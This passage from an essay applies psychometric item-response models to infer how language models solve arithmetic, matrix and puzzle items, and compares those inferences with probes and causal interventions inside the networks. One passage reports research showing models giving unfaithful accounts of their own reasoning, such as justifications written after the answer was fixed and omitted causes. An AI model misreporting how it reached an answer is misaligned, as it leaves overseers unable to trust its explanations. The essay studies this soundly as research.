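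The individual answers do contain evidence of the two methods, because people who do well on common sums with carrying tend to do badly on rare sums without it. Mislevy and Verhelst published a mixture model in 1990 that uses such evidence. The researcher writes a separate Q-matrix for each strategy, and the model estimates how many people use each strategy and how likely each person is to be using it. Suppose someone solves four of five common sums with carrying but only one of five rare sums without it. At the rates in the table, a person who recalls sums is about 400 times as likely to give these answers as one who uses the column method.

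Mark Wilson's saltus (Latin for "leap") model is a more restricted version intended for stages of development. It divides items into types and solvers into stages. Moving to a new stage makes all items of one type easier or harder by the same amount. The model suits Siegler's balance scale, where children who begin to consider distance as well as weight get worse at one type of conflict item while improving on others.

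Both models assume that a person uses one strategy, or stays at one stage, for the whole test. Preuß and Preckel cite work by DeShon and colleagues suggesting that the same person may solve some matrix items visually and others by verbal analysis. Yang and Embretson write that a diagnostic test should cover shifts of strategy, but that testing techniques might not yet be able to handle them.

### From a population to a single solver

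The averages in the table would be the same if every solver chose between the two methods at random for each sum. There would be no groups for a mixture model to find, and the LLTM would describe each person's average success correctly but still be wrong about every attempt. This illustrates the warning by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden that a model of differences between people need not describe the processes within any of them.

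This is hard to test further with people, because someone who sees the same sum twice may remember it. A language model can attempt the same sum a hundred times in fresh conversations. If its method depends on the sum, it should solve some common sums with carrying about 73 percent of the time and others about 27 percent. If it chooses a method at random on each attempt, it should solve each of these sums about half the time. In METR's data, success depended heavily on the particular task. According to figures that Zhao cites, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected from independent runs.

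Repetition alone can't distinguish a model that switches between methods at random from one that always uses a single method affected by both carrying and rarity, because both would solve these sums half the time. But their wrong answers might differ. On 27 + 35, a model that adds by columns and doesn't carry answers 52 instead of 62. If a model recalls the wrong sum, its answer wouldn't necessarily be exactly 10 too low.

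## Comparing the inferred procedure with evidence from inside the model

Even well-chosen items can't distinguish between procedures that give the same answer to every item. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that psychologists face this problem when they study how people store information, and that neither answers nor response times can solve it.

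Anderson was writing about a dispute over whether a mental image of a letter is something like a picture or a list of abstract statements about the letter's lines and angles. In an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, people saw tilted letters and decided whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. One model of this task stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. Anderson described a second model that stores a list of lines with their lengths and angles, and changes one number, the angle of tilt, in equally small steps. Both models give the same answers and take longer when the letter is tilted further.

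He also gave a general recipe for such copies. If each picture corresponds to exactly one list and each list to exactly one picture, the list model can copy any step of the picture model by translating its list into a picture, carrying out the step and translating the result back. If f turns pictures into lists and T is a step on pictures, the matching step on lists applies f⁻¹, then T, then f. The two models pass through corresponding states and always give the same responses. To match response times as well, the list model must translate quickly enough, and Anderson thought too little was known about the brain to rule this out. Often the list model doesn't need to translate at all, as when it changes a single angle.

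Behavioural data therefore support a representation only in combination with the processes that work on it. In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that Anderson's theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected the assumption that an invertible function links the states of rival theories, and argued that different representations can produce qualitatively different performance. This is a good objection wherever one procedure discards information that another keeps. For example, the solver that sorts colour codes loses their original order, so it fails on the row 5, 2, 8.

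Anderson still thought testing was worthwhile, because many models make different predictions, and evidence that refutes one model also refutes every other model that makes the same predictions. He accepted that looking directly into the brain could settle the matter, but in 1978 nobody could see anything like a picture or a proposition there. Researchers who have a language model's weights are better off, because they can record and change any number the network computes. They also know how many layers the network has, which limits how much translating it could do before it writes the next token.

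The argument has come up again in research that uses language models to explain human thinking. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that a language model can solve the same task as people but use different representations, algorithms or search strategies. They recommend comparing models and using tasks on which theories make different predictions, and they see research on the networks' internals as a second source of evidence.

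### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small neural networks can reach the same perfect score in different ways. They trained the networks on addition modulo 59, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 is 2. Many of the networks learned to represent the numbers as points on circles.

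Some of these networks used what the researchers call the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out the sum from where this midpoint lies. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 6 lie on the line that runs through 3, the centre and 9. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

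| Pair with sum 6 | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.5 |
| 12 and 6 | 0 |

A midpoint near the centre gives little information, because pairs of opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, all have their midpoint there but have different sums. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite each other on one circle is closer together on another. As a result, both kinds of network answered every sum correctly.

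The networks made no errors for an LLTM to explain, but a network also gives each possible answer a score and chooses the answer with the highest score. The score of the correct answer depended on the difference between the two numbers in the Pizza network, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, but not in the Clock network. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula.

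When only one circle was left, the difference in scores also became a difference in accuracy. The Pizza network got 32.8 percent of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the numbers. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the numbers. That difference is therefore a radical for the Pizza network and an incidental for the Clock network, which an ordinary test would not have revealed.

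The algorithm a network learned depended partly on its design. Networks that relied more on attention, the component that combines information from different positions in the input, tended towards the Clock algorithm, and some networks may have mixed the two. Only about 34 percent of the one-layer networks used circles. An evaluator therefore can't assume that two models with the same training data and score use the same procedure.

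*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. So whether the networks use the same procedure depends on how finely we describe it. The finer description is the useful one for a test designer here, because only it predicts which sums will fail when part of the network is missing.

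### Reading a variable and changing it

Researchers look for an operation inside a network in two main ways. In the first, probing, they record the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a variable from the activations, such as whether a sum needs a carry. If the probe predicts the variable accurately on new inputs, the activations contain information about it.

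Finding information in a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution against inferring too much from the presence of information. A network may compute something that plays no part in its answer. The probe may also do some of the computing itself, since a classifier that receives the digits of a sum could learn to work out the carry. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on a network with random weights.

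The second way is causal intervention, in which researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as the process model predicts. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called an interchange intervention. In one of its tasks, a language model must decide whether a price lies between two bounds. A solver could check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then say yes if both are true.

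Suppose the model correctly outputs "yes" when asked whether 8 dollars lies between 5 and 10 dollars. The researchers then run it on a price of 3 dollars, take the part of the activations that supposedly records whether the price is above the lower bound, and copy it into the run with 8 dollars. If this part does record that, the output should change to "no". They repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the output matches the prediction.

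A successful transplant provides evidence that the network uses the variable, which a probe can't provide. But this evidence applies only to the inputs tested, and it doesn't rule out other ways the network could reach the answer.

### What a carry column would have found

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 without writing any steps. They found parallel pathways. One estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

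Suppose an evaluator had seen only the model's answers and fitted an LLTM with a column for carrying. On two-digit sums, a capable model would probably make too few errors to estimate the effect of carrying. On harder sums solved in the same way, the estimate would depend on which items the evaluator had chosen.

The parallel procedure doesn't include a carrying step. If the pathways handled all sums equally well, the basic parameter for carrying would be about zero, and the evaluator would rightly reject the school method. But sums that need a carry also have larger units digits, which add up to 12.7 on average, compared with 6 for other sums, if all pairs of digits are equally common. A pathway that did worse with large digits would therefore make carrying look difficult, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model carries. Comparing sums such as 34 + 25 and 35 + 25 would reduce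 this risk, because the digits are nearly the same but only the second sum needs a carry.

As with the subtraction bugs, the wrong answers would be more informative. A solver that forgets to carry gives an answer that is 10 too low, and only on sums that need a carry. A solver that gets the last digit right but misjudges the size of the sum can be 10 too low or 10 too high on any sum:

| Sum | Correct answer | Forgotten carry | Misjudged size |
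|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85 | 85 or 105 |
| 32 + 54 | 86 | – | 76 or 96 |

An answer of 105 to the first sum is evidence against a forgotten carry, even though 85 fits both accounts.

Small networks trained only on addition can be more complicated still. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a finding by Quirke and Barez about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers added long numbers in parallel streams for the different digits and used different algorithms at different positions. A single carry column for all positions could be wrong for such a network, even if some positions do use a carry.

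### Looking for a plan in school mathematics

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, came close to combining designed items with internal evidence. They generated school mathematics problems from dependency graphs, which show which quantities are needed to calculate each of the others. A simple problem might state that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and ask for Y. The shortest solution is to calculate X and then Y, without calculating E. Because a program builds each problem from its graph, researchers know exactly which operations the solution needs and could fill in a Q-matrix without expert judgement.

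The team trained a small model from scratch on these problems and their shortest solutions. To keep the arithmetic easy, all numbers wrapped around at 23. The model solved 99 percent of new problems of the same kind and most problems longer than any in its training. In the harder of two sets, for example, training problems needed up to 21 operations and test problems up to 32. Solutions with 21 operations could follow at least 90 trillion patterns, far too many for the model to have memorized.

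The model also rarely calculated anything it didn't need, which suggests that it identified the necessary quantities before it started writing. To test this, Ye and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the activations at the end of the question whether each quantity was necessary. On the harder set, the probe was correct for 99.6 percent of quantities in problems with 21 operations and 95.5 percent in problems with 32. Other probes predicted which quantities the model had already calculated, their values, and which quantities it could calculate next. The same probes did worse on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from what the model had learned.

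The probes' errors matched the model's mistakes. The team replaced the question in some problems with one about another quantity, which made the model more likely to calculate quantities it didn't need. On the harder set, when the question came after the problem, the probe was right for about 90 percent of all quantities. But among the unnecessary quantities that the model went on to calculate, the probe had correctly classified only 17 to 24 percent as unnecessary before the solution began. It had wrongly classified the rest as necessary.

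This link between the probe's errors and the written solution is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation, because the team did not change the supposed plan to see whether the solution changed with it. The activations also contained information about which quantities depended on which others, even where the answer did not require it, so a researcher who treated every readable variable as a step in the solution would have included steps the model did not need.

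Ye and colleagues also found that depth mattered. A network with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than one with 4 wide layers, even though the wider network was twice as large. This fits their explanation that the model has to work through several internal steps before it writes anything. An LLTM could test this explanation further with one column for the number of written operations and another for the number of links between the question and the quantities given at the start.

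### Predicting which new items the model will fail

If researchers have found the procedure behind a model's correct answers, they should be able to predict when the model will fail. Huang and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks. They changed the inputs in ten ways that should not matter, such as using a different currency in the price task, and tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

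Their main method, counterfactual simulation, transplants the relevant variable from the new input into inputs that the model is known to answer correctly. If these runs produce the answers the process model predicts, the new answer is probably correct. The team compared this method with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its own answer, and with a probe trained on the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often each method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. The confidence result is the best of several versions.

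| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 96% → 91% | 63% | 63% | 86% |
| Names in a sentence, different language | 98% → 83% | 77% | 61% | almost 100% |
| Recall of facts, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 74% | 86% | 93% |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 77% | 69% | 81% |
| Following an instruction, longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 93% | 83% | 86% |

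The transplant was the best method for eight of the ten changes and beat the earlier methods by about 14 percent on average. For prices in the usual currency, the probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones about 96 percent of the time, but this dropped to 63 percent when the currency changed. A probe trained on the variable the researchers had located fell almost as far, to 69 percent. The probes had presumably learned signs of a correct answer specific to the familiar inputs.

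The method worked best where researchers already understood the task. On familiar MMLU questions, it did no better than confidence. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the questions having little in common beyond the multiple-choice format. They also found some variables in early layers that strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computed them correctly whether or not its final answer was right. To predict difficulty, a researcher needs a variable that the model sometimes computes incorrectly.

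Internal features can also predict behaviour without causing it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared many small models on tasks where two rules fit the training examples. One task was turning English statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front works for "The dog is hungry" but fails for "The dog that can bark is hungry", where *is* must move, not *can*. Certain attention patterns predicted which models would follow sentence structure on new examples, even though experiments on the patterns suggested that they suppressed this behaviour.

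This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, who predicted errors on individual items within one model. Across many models, an attention pattern may be a trace of how the model learned the structural rule, with no effect on how it applies the rule. Such a feature may help researchers choose between models, but it would be a poor candidate for an operation in a process model.

For hard problems, such predictions are at an early stage. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) organised a competition based on olympiad mathematics, in which entrants predict whether a model that solves a problem will also solve most altered versions of it. On a sample of the data where guessing would be right half the time, a simple probe was right 58 percent of the time and a method based on the model's confidence during reasoning was right 69 percent of the time. The margins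 of error were wide, at about 8 and 10 points respectively. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes detecting such failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

### Stated rules and written reasoning

A language model's reasoning traces and stated rules are comparable to what Carpenter, Just and Shell's students said when talking aloud. But a clear explanation can differ from the procedure researchers find inside the network, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition by describing carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately.

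Shah and colleagues summarise several ways reasoning traces have misled researchers. Models can write a justification for an answer that was already determined or biased by something in the prompt, and they can leave out what actually led them to the answer. Researchers can sometimes read information about the answer from the activations before the model has written the trace. In the shift-cipher study, GPT-4 often gave the right word after writing wrong letters, so the letters can't have fully determined its answer.

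A trace can still affect the model's later output. When Serval changed the count in Qwen3-8B's earlier answer, the model continued from the changed number every time. Evaluators can test a reasoning trace in the same way by changing one intermediate result and checking whether the final answer changes to match. They need a system that lets them edit the trace, but they don't need access to the activations.

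The ConceptARC study is the most detailed comparison of rules stated by models and by people. Beger and colleagues sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended idea, fitted the worked examples in an unintended way, or did not fit the examples. The last four columns of the table below give percentages of the correct grids. The models received the puzzles as text and could use programming tools.

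| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73% | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

The size of the difference between o3 and people depends on how the unclassifiable human rules are counted. The earlier comparison of 7 percent for people with 27 percent for o3 in effect counts them all as intended. If none were intended, the human share would be 26 percent and the difference would almost disappear. If they resemble the classified rules, which seems the most reasonable guess, the human share is about 9 percent. The classification also involved judgement. When four team members independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85 percent of the time.

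The models' rules nearly always matched their grids, but this doesn't prove that the rules produced the grids. A better test is to treat each rule as a process model and use it to predict answers to new items.

One of Claude's rules shows how this would work. The task was to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule was to pick the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, presumably because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one. This worked on all the examples and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. Suppose, however, that a cross of 5 squares lies on top of a solid 5 by 5 block. The cross fills 5 of the 9 squares in its rectangle, or 56 percent, while the visible part of the block fills 20 of 25, or 80 percent. Following the rule would give the cross, which is wrong. If Claude gave this answer and made the predicted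 mistake on similar grids, that would be good evidence that it followed the rule it had written. If Claude chose the block, the rule would be a poor description of what it did.

### From an item analysis to an intervention

The two kinds of evidence are most useful when the item analysis comes first and predicts what researchers should find in the network. Suppose an evaluator has tested a model on addition and the results favour the school method. Carrying has a positive basic parameter even when the sums have similar digits, and most wrong answers are 10 too low. If the model carries, some part of the network must hold the carry before the model writes the tens digit. The evaluator should write down this prediction, and what would count against it, before examining the activations.

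Next, a probe can help find where the network might hold the carry, but it shouldn't be able to succeed just by detecting large digits. The evaluator can train the probe on some pairs of digits, test it on others and include closely matched sums such as 34 + 25 and 35 + 25. A network with random weights provides a baseline.

The evaluator then transplants what the network has computed from the units digits of one sum into another sum. With 36 + 59 as the source, the transplanted part should hold a 5 to write down and a 1 to carry. If the evaluator copies it into a run on 12 + 34, which normally gives 46, the possible procedures predict different answers:

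| What the network does | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Writes the 5 and carries the 1 to the tens | 55 |
| Combines a last digit of 5 with a rough size of about 46 | 45 |
| Copies the whole answer from the source | 95 |
| Doesn't use the transplanted part | 46 |

The tens digits have to differ between the two sums. With 32 + 54 instead of 12 + 34, the school method would also predict 95, and the evaluator couldn't distinguish carrying from copying the answer. The evaluator should repeat the transplant with many pairs of sums and report how often each prediction is correct. Transplanting an unrelated but equally large part of the activations shows how often the answer changes just because the network was disturbed.

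Finally, the evaluator checks whether interfering with the carry changes difficulty on the items that the Q-matrix names. They can weaken the signal for a carry and give the model the whole test again. Suppose this has the following effect:

| | No carry | Carry | Basic parameter for carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 95% | 88% | 0.95 |
| After the intervention | 94% | 40% | 3.16 |

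The basic parameter is the difference in log-odds between sums that need a carry and sums that don't. It rises here because the damage mostly affects sums that need a carry, as the process model predicts. The new errors should also be 10 too low. If the intervention had lowered the log-odds by 2 for both kinds of sum, the parameter would have stayed at 0.95. The evaluator would then have damaged something that all sums need, and the result would not support the carry column.

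A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The Pizza networks had several circles that could compensate for each other's weaknesses, and a language model may also store the carry in more than one place. If weakening one copy has no effect, the evaluator should look for others before rejecting the process model. But an evaluator who keeps searching until an intervention works has to confirm the result on new sums, as with a Q-matrix chosen from many.

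All of this requires access to the model's activations, which companies usually don't give outsiders for closed models. An outside evaluator can apply the procedure to a model with downloadable weights, but the Clock and Pizza networks show why the result may not carry over to a closed model with the same scores. To test the closed model itself, the evaluator would have to rely on the model's wrong answers and any reasoning trace they can edit, or ask the company to run the interventions.

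## When item features do not measure the intended steps

A column in a Q-matrix can be named for one step but measure another, and an item can require a step that has no column. The model can fit the data well despite either fault. Because these faults are in the items, researchers can often find them by changing the items, without access to the solver's internals.

### Steps with no column

For Kubinger's statistics exam, the LLTM fitted only after he added columns for text length and position in the booklet. Baghaei and Kubinger describe a similar result from 2008, when Sonnleitner tried to explain the difficulty of German reading items. His first eight features, which included how complex a text's statements were, how coherent the text was and whether readers had to infer causes, did not reproduce the item difficulties. The LLTM explained them well enough once he added features of the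 answer format, such as the number of options and the number of correct ones.

The answer format can greatly affect the chance of guessing correctly. A blind guess has a 25 percent chance of being correct if exactly one of four options is right, but only about a 3 percent chance if any combination of five options may be right.

Embretson and Wetzel's 1987 process model of multiple-choice reading items included the answer options from the start. In the model, people first understand the text, then compare the question and the options with it, confirming one option and ruling out others. Both stages affected difficulty, but deciding among the options mattered more than the text, so a researcher who coded only the text would have missed the larger part of what made these items hard.

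Missing columns leave a pattern in the differences between the Rasch and LLTM difficulties. If items near the end of a booklet are all harder than the LLTM predicts, position is a likely cause. To check, the researcher gives different people the same items in different orders and treats an item that appears in two positions as two items with the same base difficulty but different position effects. If an item has a difficulty of 0.3 near the start and 0.5 near the end, the later position adds 0.2. Hohensinn and colleagues found a small fatigue effect of this kind in a large mathematics test, while Hahne found no position effect in a matrix test given in six different orders.

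When a language model gets each item in a fresh conversation, booklet position cannot affect its answers. The order of the answer options still might, and the same design can measure that effect. The researcher can also ask the items without options. If a column's effect then disappears, it came from the options.

### Options that give away the answer

In multiple-choice items, solvers can sometimes work out the answer from the options alone. This happened with RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated matrix items that Zhang, Gao and colleagues published in 2019 to train and test neural networks. Each of the seven wrong options differed from the right answer in one attribute, such as size or colour. A solver could therefore find the answer without looking at the matrix, by choosing the option with the most common value of every attribute, as in the earlier example of the large black square.

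In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the answer options alone, without the matrices. The networks still scored far above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. For such a solver, the number of rules in the matrix is an incidental, a feature that does not affect an item's difficulty.

Their corrected dataset, Impartial-RAVEN, applies the remedy from that example to three attributes. Its eight answer options cover every combination of the right value and one wrong value for each attribute. Networks that saw only these options scored close to chance.

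### Relational complexity

Cognitive scientists have long studied whether problems are hard because of how many things people must consider at once. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It defines the relational complexity of a task as the smallest number of independently varying things a solver must hold together for one reasoning step. If a matrix's rule runs only along the row, the solver combines the two known figures in that row, so the complexity is 2. If the missing figure must satisfy both a row rule and a column rule, the solver combines four known figures, so the complexity is 4. The team treats how hard it is to make out each figure as a separate property, called operand complexity.

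The REL benchmark has tasks from algebra, biology and chemistry. The algebra tasks are matrix items that use numbers instead of figures, and some are extended to three dimensions. The team tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were among the leading models of late 2025. Each algebra item had eight options, so guessing would score 12.5 percent. In the table, n is the number of entries in a row.

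| Rule | Stated complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A1: constant value | 1 | almost perfect |
| A2: add a fixed amount at each step | 2 | almost perfect, about 91% on 30 × 30 grids |
| A3: same values in every row, reordered | n | near chance for Claude and Gemini on 30 × 30 grids |
| A4: add or subtract the other entries in the row | n | 21% for GPT on 9 × 9 grids, chance for the others |
| A5: sum of four earlier entries | 4 | 56–64% on small inputs, 77–87% on large ones |
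| A6: sum of five earlier entries | 5 | 41–50% on small inputs, 53–64% on large ones |
| A7: sum of neighbours, modulo 7 | 6 | about 12% |

This design lets the team change the complexity without changing the number of entities. A 30 × 30 grid has 900 entries under any rule, but the stated complexity is 2 for a progression and 30 for a reordering. The main biology task works the same way. The model gets DNA sequences and a family tree for a set of taxa (groups of organisms), usually 50, and has to name all the distantly related taxa that share a stretch of DNA they did not inherit from a common ancestor. The complexity is the number of such taxa, which the team varied from 2 to 25. Average accuracy fell from 35 percent with 4 taxa to 1 percent with 25.

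In a chemistry task, the model had to decide whether all the molecules in a set had the same chemical formula. The complexity stayed at 2 while the number of entities, here molecules, grew. Accuracy rose from 56 percent with 5 molecules to 71 percent with 50, so the number of entities is a poor measure of difficulty. The team goes further and concludes that models struggle to process many things at once.

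### What the complexity score counts

REL counts complexity differently across tasks. The formula task gets a 2 because the model can go through the molecules one at a time, remembering only the shared formula and the current molecule. A4 has a stated complexity of n, but a solver can add up a row one entry at a time, remembering only the running total and the next number, so by the same reasoning that part of A4 would get a 2. A solver can also handle a reordered row two items at a time, by taking each value from a complete row and looking for it in the incomplete one. For these rules, n is the number of entries in the definition, and a model that writes a reasoning trace may never need to hold them all at once.

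A4 also requires more work than A3, although both rules have a stated complexity of n. A3 only requires the solver to compare two rows, whereas A4 requires the solver to work out from the complete rows which columns to add and which to subtract. A 3 × 3 grid allows 4 combinations of signs, a 9 × 9 grid allows 256, and a 30 × 30 grid allows more than 500 million. A solver could avoid trying them all by solving a system of equations, but that is still much harder than comparing two rows.

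A7 is the only rule with modular arithmetic, so its difficulty may have little to do with the number of neighbours. That number is also unclear, because the stated complexity is 6 but the algorithm in the appendix uses only four neighbours (above, below, left and right, wrapping around at the grid's edges). If the team used this algorithm, A7 has as many operands as A5, which the models often solved.

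There is an even shorter route. In a 3 × 3 grid with the rows 1 2 0, 2 3 1 and 4 5 3, the neighbours of the central 3 add up to 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, as the rule requires. The diagonal 1, 3, 3 adds up to 7, and in every 3 × 3 grid that satisfies this rule, each diagonal adds up to a multiple of 7. A solver who knew this could find the centre from two opposite corners. The definition is based on the smallest number of things a solver must hold together, and nobody can determine that number from the rule without considering other procedures.

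Number size also had a large effect. On 9 × 9 grids with reordered rows, increasing the numbers from 5 to 20 digits lowered GPT's accuracy from 91 to 36 percent and Claude's from 75 to 34 percent, although the relational complexity stayed the same. The REL team attributes the effect to operand complexity, which would need its own column in a Q-matrix. Larger numbers had also made items harder for some models in *GSM-Symbolic*.

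The team's reading of the written answers suggests another source of difficulty in A3. Claude often considered several possible rules, kept returning to the same ones and ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude then almost always found the missing value. The hard part was apparently finding the rule, not combining n values. This would also explain why the models did better on larger inputs for A5 and A6, since those inputs contain more examples of the rule.

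### Scoring that creates the same curve

In the biology task, an answer counts as correct only if the model names exactly the right taxa. Accuracy would therefore fall with more taxa even if the model dealt with each one separately, because the success probabilities multiply. The team also tried a prompt that told the model to look for shared stretches of DNA, check them for consistency and then consult the tree. The table compares the results from this prompt with the accuracy expected if the model finds each taxon independently. In that case, 45 percent accuracy with 4 taxa implies a success rate of about 82 percent per taxon, which predicts about 14 percent accuracy with 10 taxa (0.82¹⁰).

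| Taxa to find | Ordinary prompt | Predicted | Step-by-step prompt | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | – | 65% | – |
| 10 | 15% | 14% | 25% | 34% |
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 25 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 7% |

The team took the shrinking benefit of the step-by-step prompt as evidence that the model cannot track many taxa at once. But the figures would be much the same if the model missed each taxon independently of the others. The misses are not random from one run to the next, however. When the team ran GPT-5.2 five times per question and kept the best result, accuracy did not improve at 10 or 20 taxa, so the model may consistently overlook the same ones. This test had only 15 questions at each level. Scoring each taxon separately would show whether the chance of finding one falls as the number of others grows, as the team's explanation requires.

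The chemistry results have a different scoring problem. Average scores fell across three tasks that each used a different measure. The formula task averaged 65.7 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no question, where guessing alone can reach about 50 percent. The task of finding the largest structure that a set of molecules shares averaged 38.1 percent, measured by overlap with the right structure. The task of listing the missing molecules with a given formula averaged 26.0 percent, measured by the share of missing molecules that the model found.

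A model may also score low on the listing task because it lists too few molecules. When GPT-5.4 had chemistry software and was given fewer than 20 molecules, it found only 11 percent of the missing ones, although 64 percent of those it listed were right. An average of about 33 molecules were missing, so it probably listed around six.

On a second biology task, accuracy fell unevenly as the number of mutations increased. GPT-5.2 received measurements for every combination of a few mutations and chose the best description of how the mutations interact. For one protein, its accuracy was 81 percent with two mutations, 28 percent with three, 46 percent with four and 13 percent with five. The last figure is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so something led the model to favour wrong options. The table of measurements also doubles with each added mutation, from 4 rows to 32 in this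 example.

The Latin Square Task, a test for people, suggests a better design. Each symbol appears once in every row and column, and the solver works out which symbol belongs in a marked cell. Zeuch, Holling and Kuhn gave the LLTM separate columns for the number of steps and for relations of different complexity. According to Baghaei and Kubinger, the most complex relations added the most difficulty, and the LLTM difficulties correlated 0.85 with the Rasch difficulties. A version of REL could likewise vary how many entries a solver must consider together and how many steps it must take in sequence, while keeping the arithmetic the same.

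### Puzzle size as difficulty

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzle size to measure difficulty in a study that attracted wide press coverage. Working at Apple, they gave reasoning models four puzzles:

- *Tower of Hanoi*, where n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- *Checker Jumping*, where two rows of n checkers swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing*, where pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.
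- *Blocks World*, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

A program checked every move and marked the answer wrong if any move was illegal. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens.

Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, accuracy collapsed to almost zero. Near this point, the models began to write shorter reasoning traces, though they had plenty of tokens left. Adding the solution algorithm to the prompt for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

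Shojaee and colleagues' own results show that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Some models solved over half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but failed River Crossing puzzles that needed about 10. No single basic parameter for a move could fit both results. The researchers suggest that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training, and they limit their claims about complexity to comparisons within one type of puzzle.

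*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that measuring difficulty by the number of moves confuses carrying out a solution with finding one. In the Tower of Hanoi, every second move shifts the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves that disk in place. The solution is long, but a solver who knows this rule never has to plan. Finding the shortest solution in Blocks World is much harder, and the original prompt asked for it even though the scoring program accepted any valid solution.

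Lawsen also found that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds three people, so even a perfect solver would have scored zero on them. This is a good objection to those items, but the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that needs 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger puzzles from a revised version of their paper.

The argument about output limits is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 8 disks need about 2,550 tokens and 12 disks about 41,000, both within the limit. Lawsen therefore suggests that the models stopped early rather than running out of tokens. Models did very well in a small number of trials that asked instead for a program to solve 15 disks. But the program is a standard textbook example that a model could recall, and writing it requires different operations from carrying out 32,767 moves.

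Shojaee and colleagues replied that with 8 disks the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255. This rules out a shortage of tokens, but the failures could still come from a small chance of error on each move. If a model makes a mistake on 2 percent of moves, its first mistake comes at move 50 on average, and it completes all 255 moves less than 1 percent of the time. A constant error rate cannot fully explain the failures, though, because Claude sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

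### What later tests found

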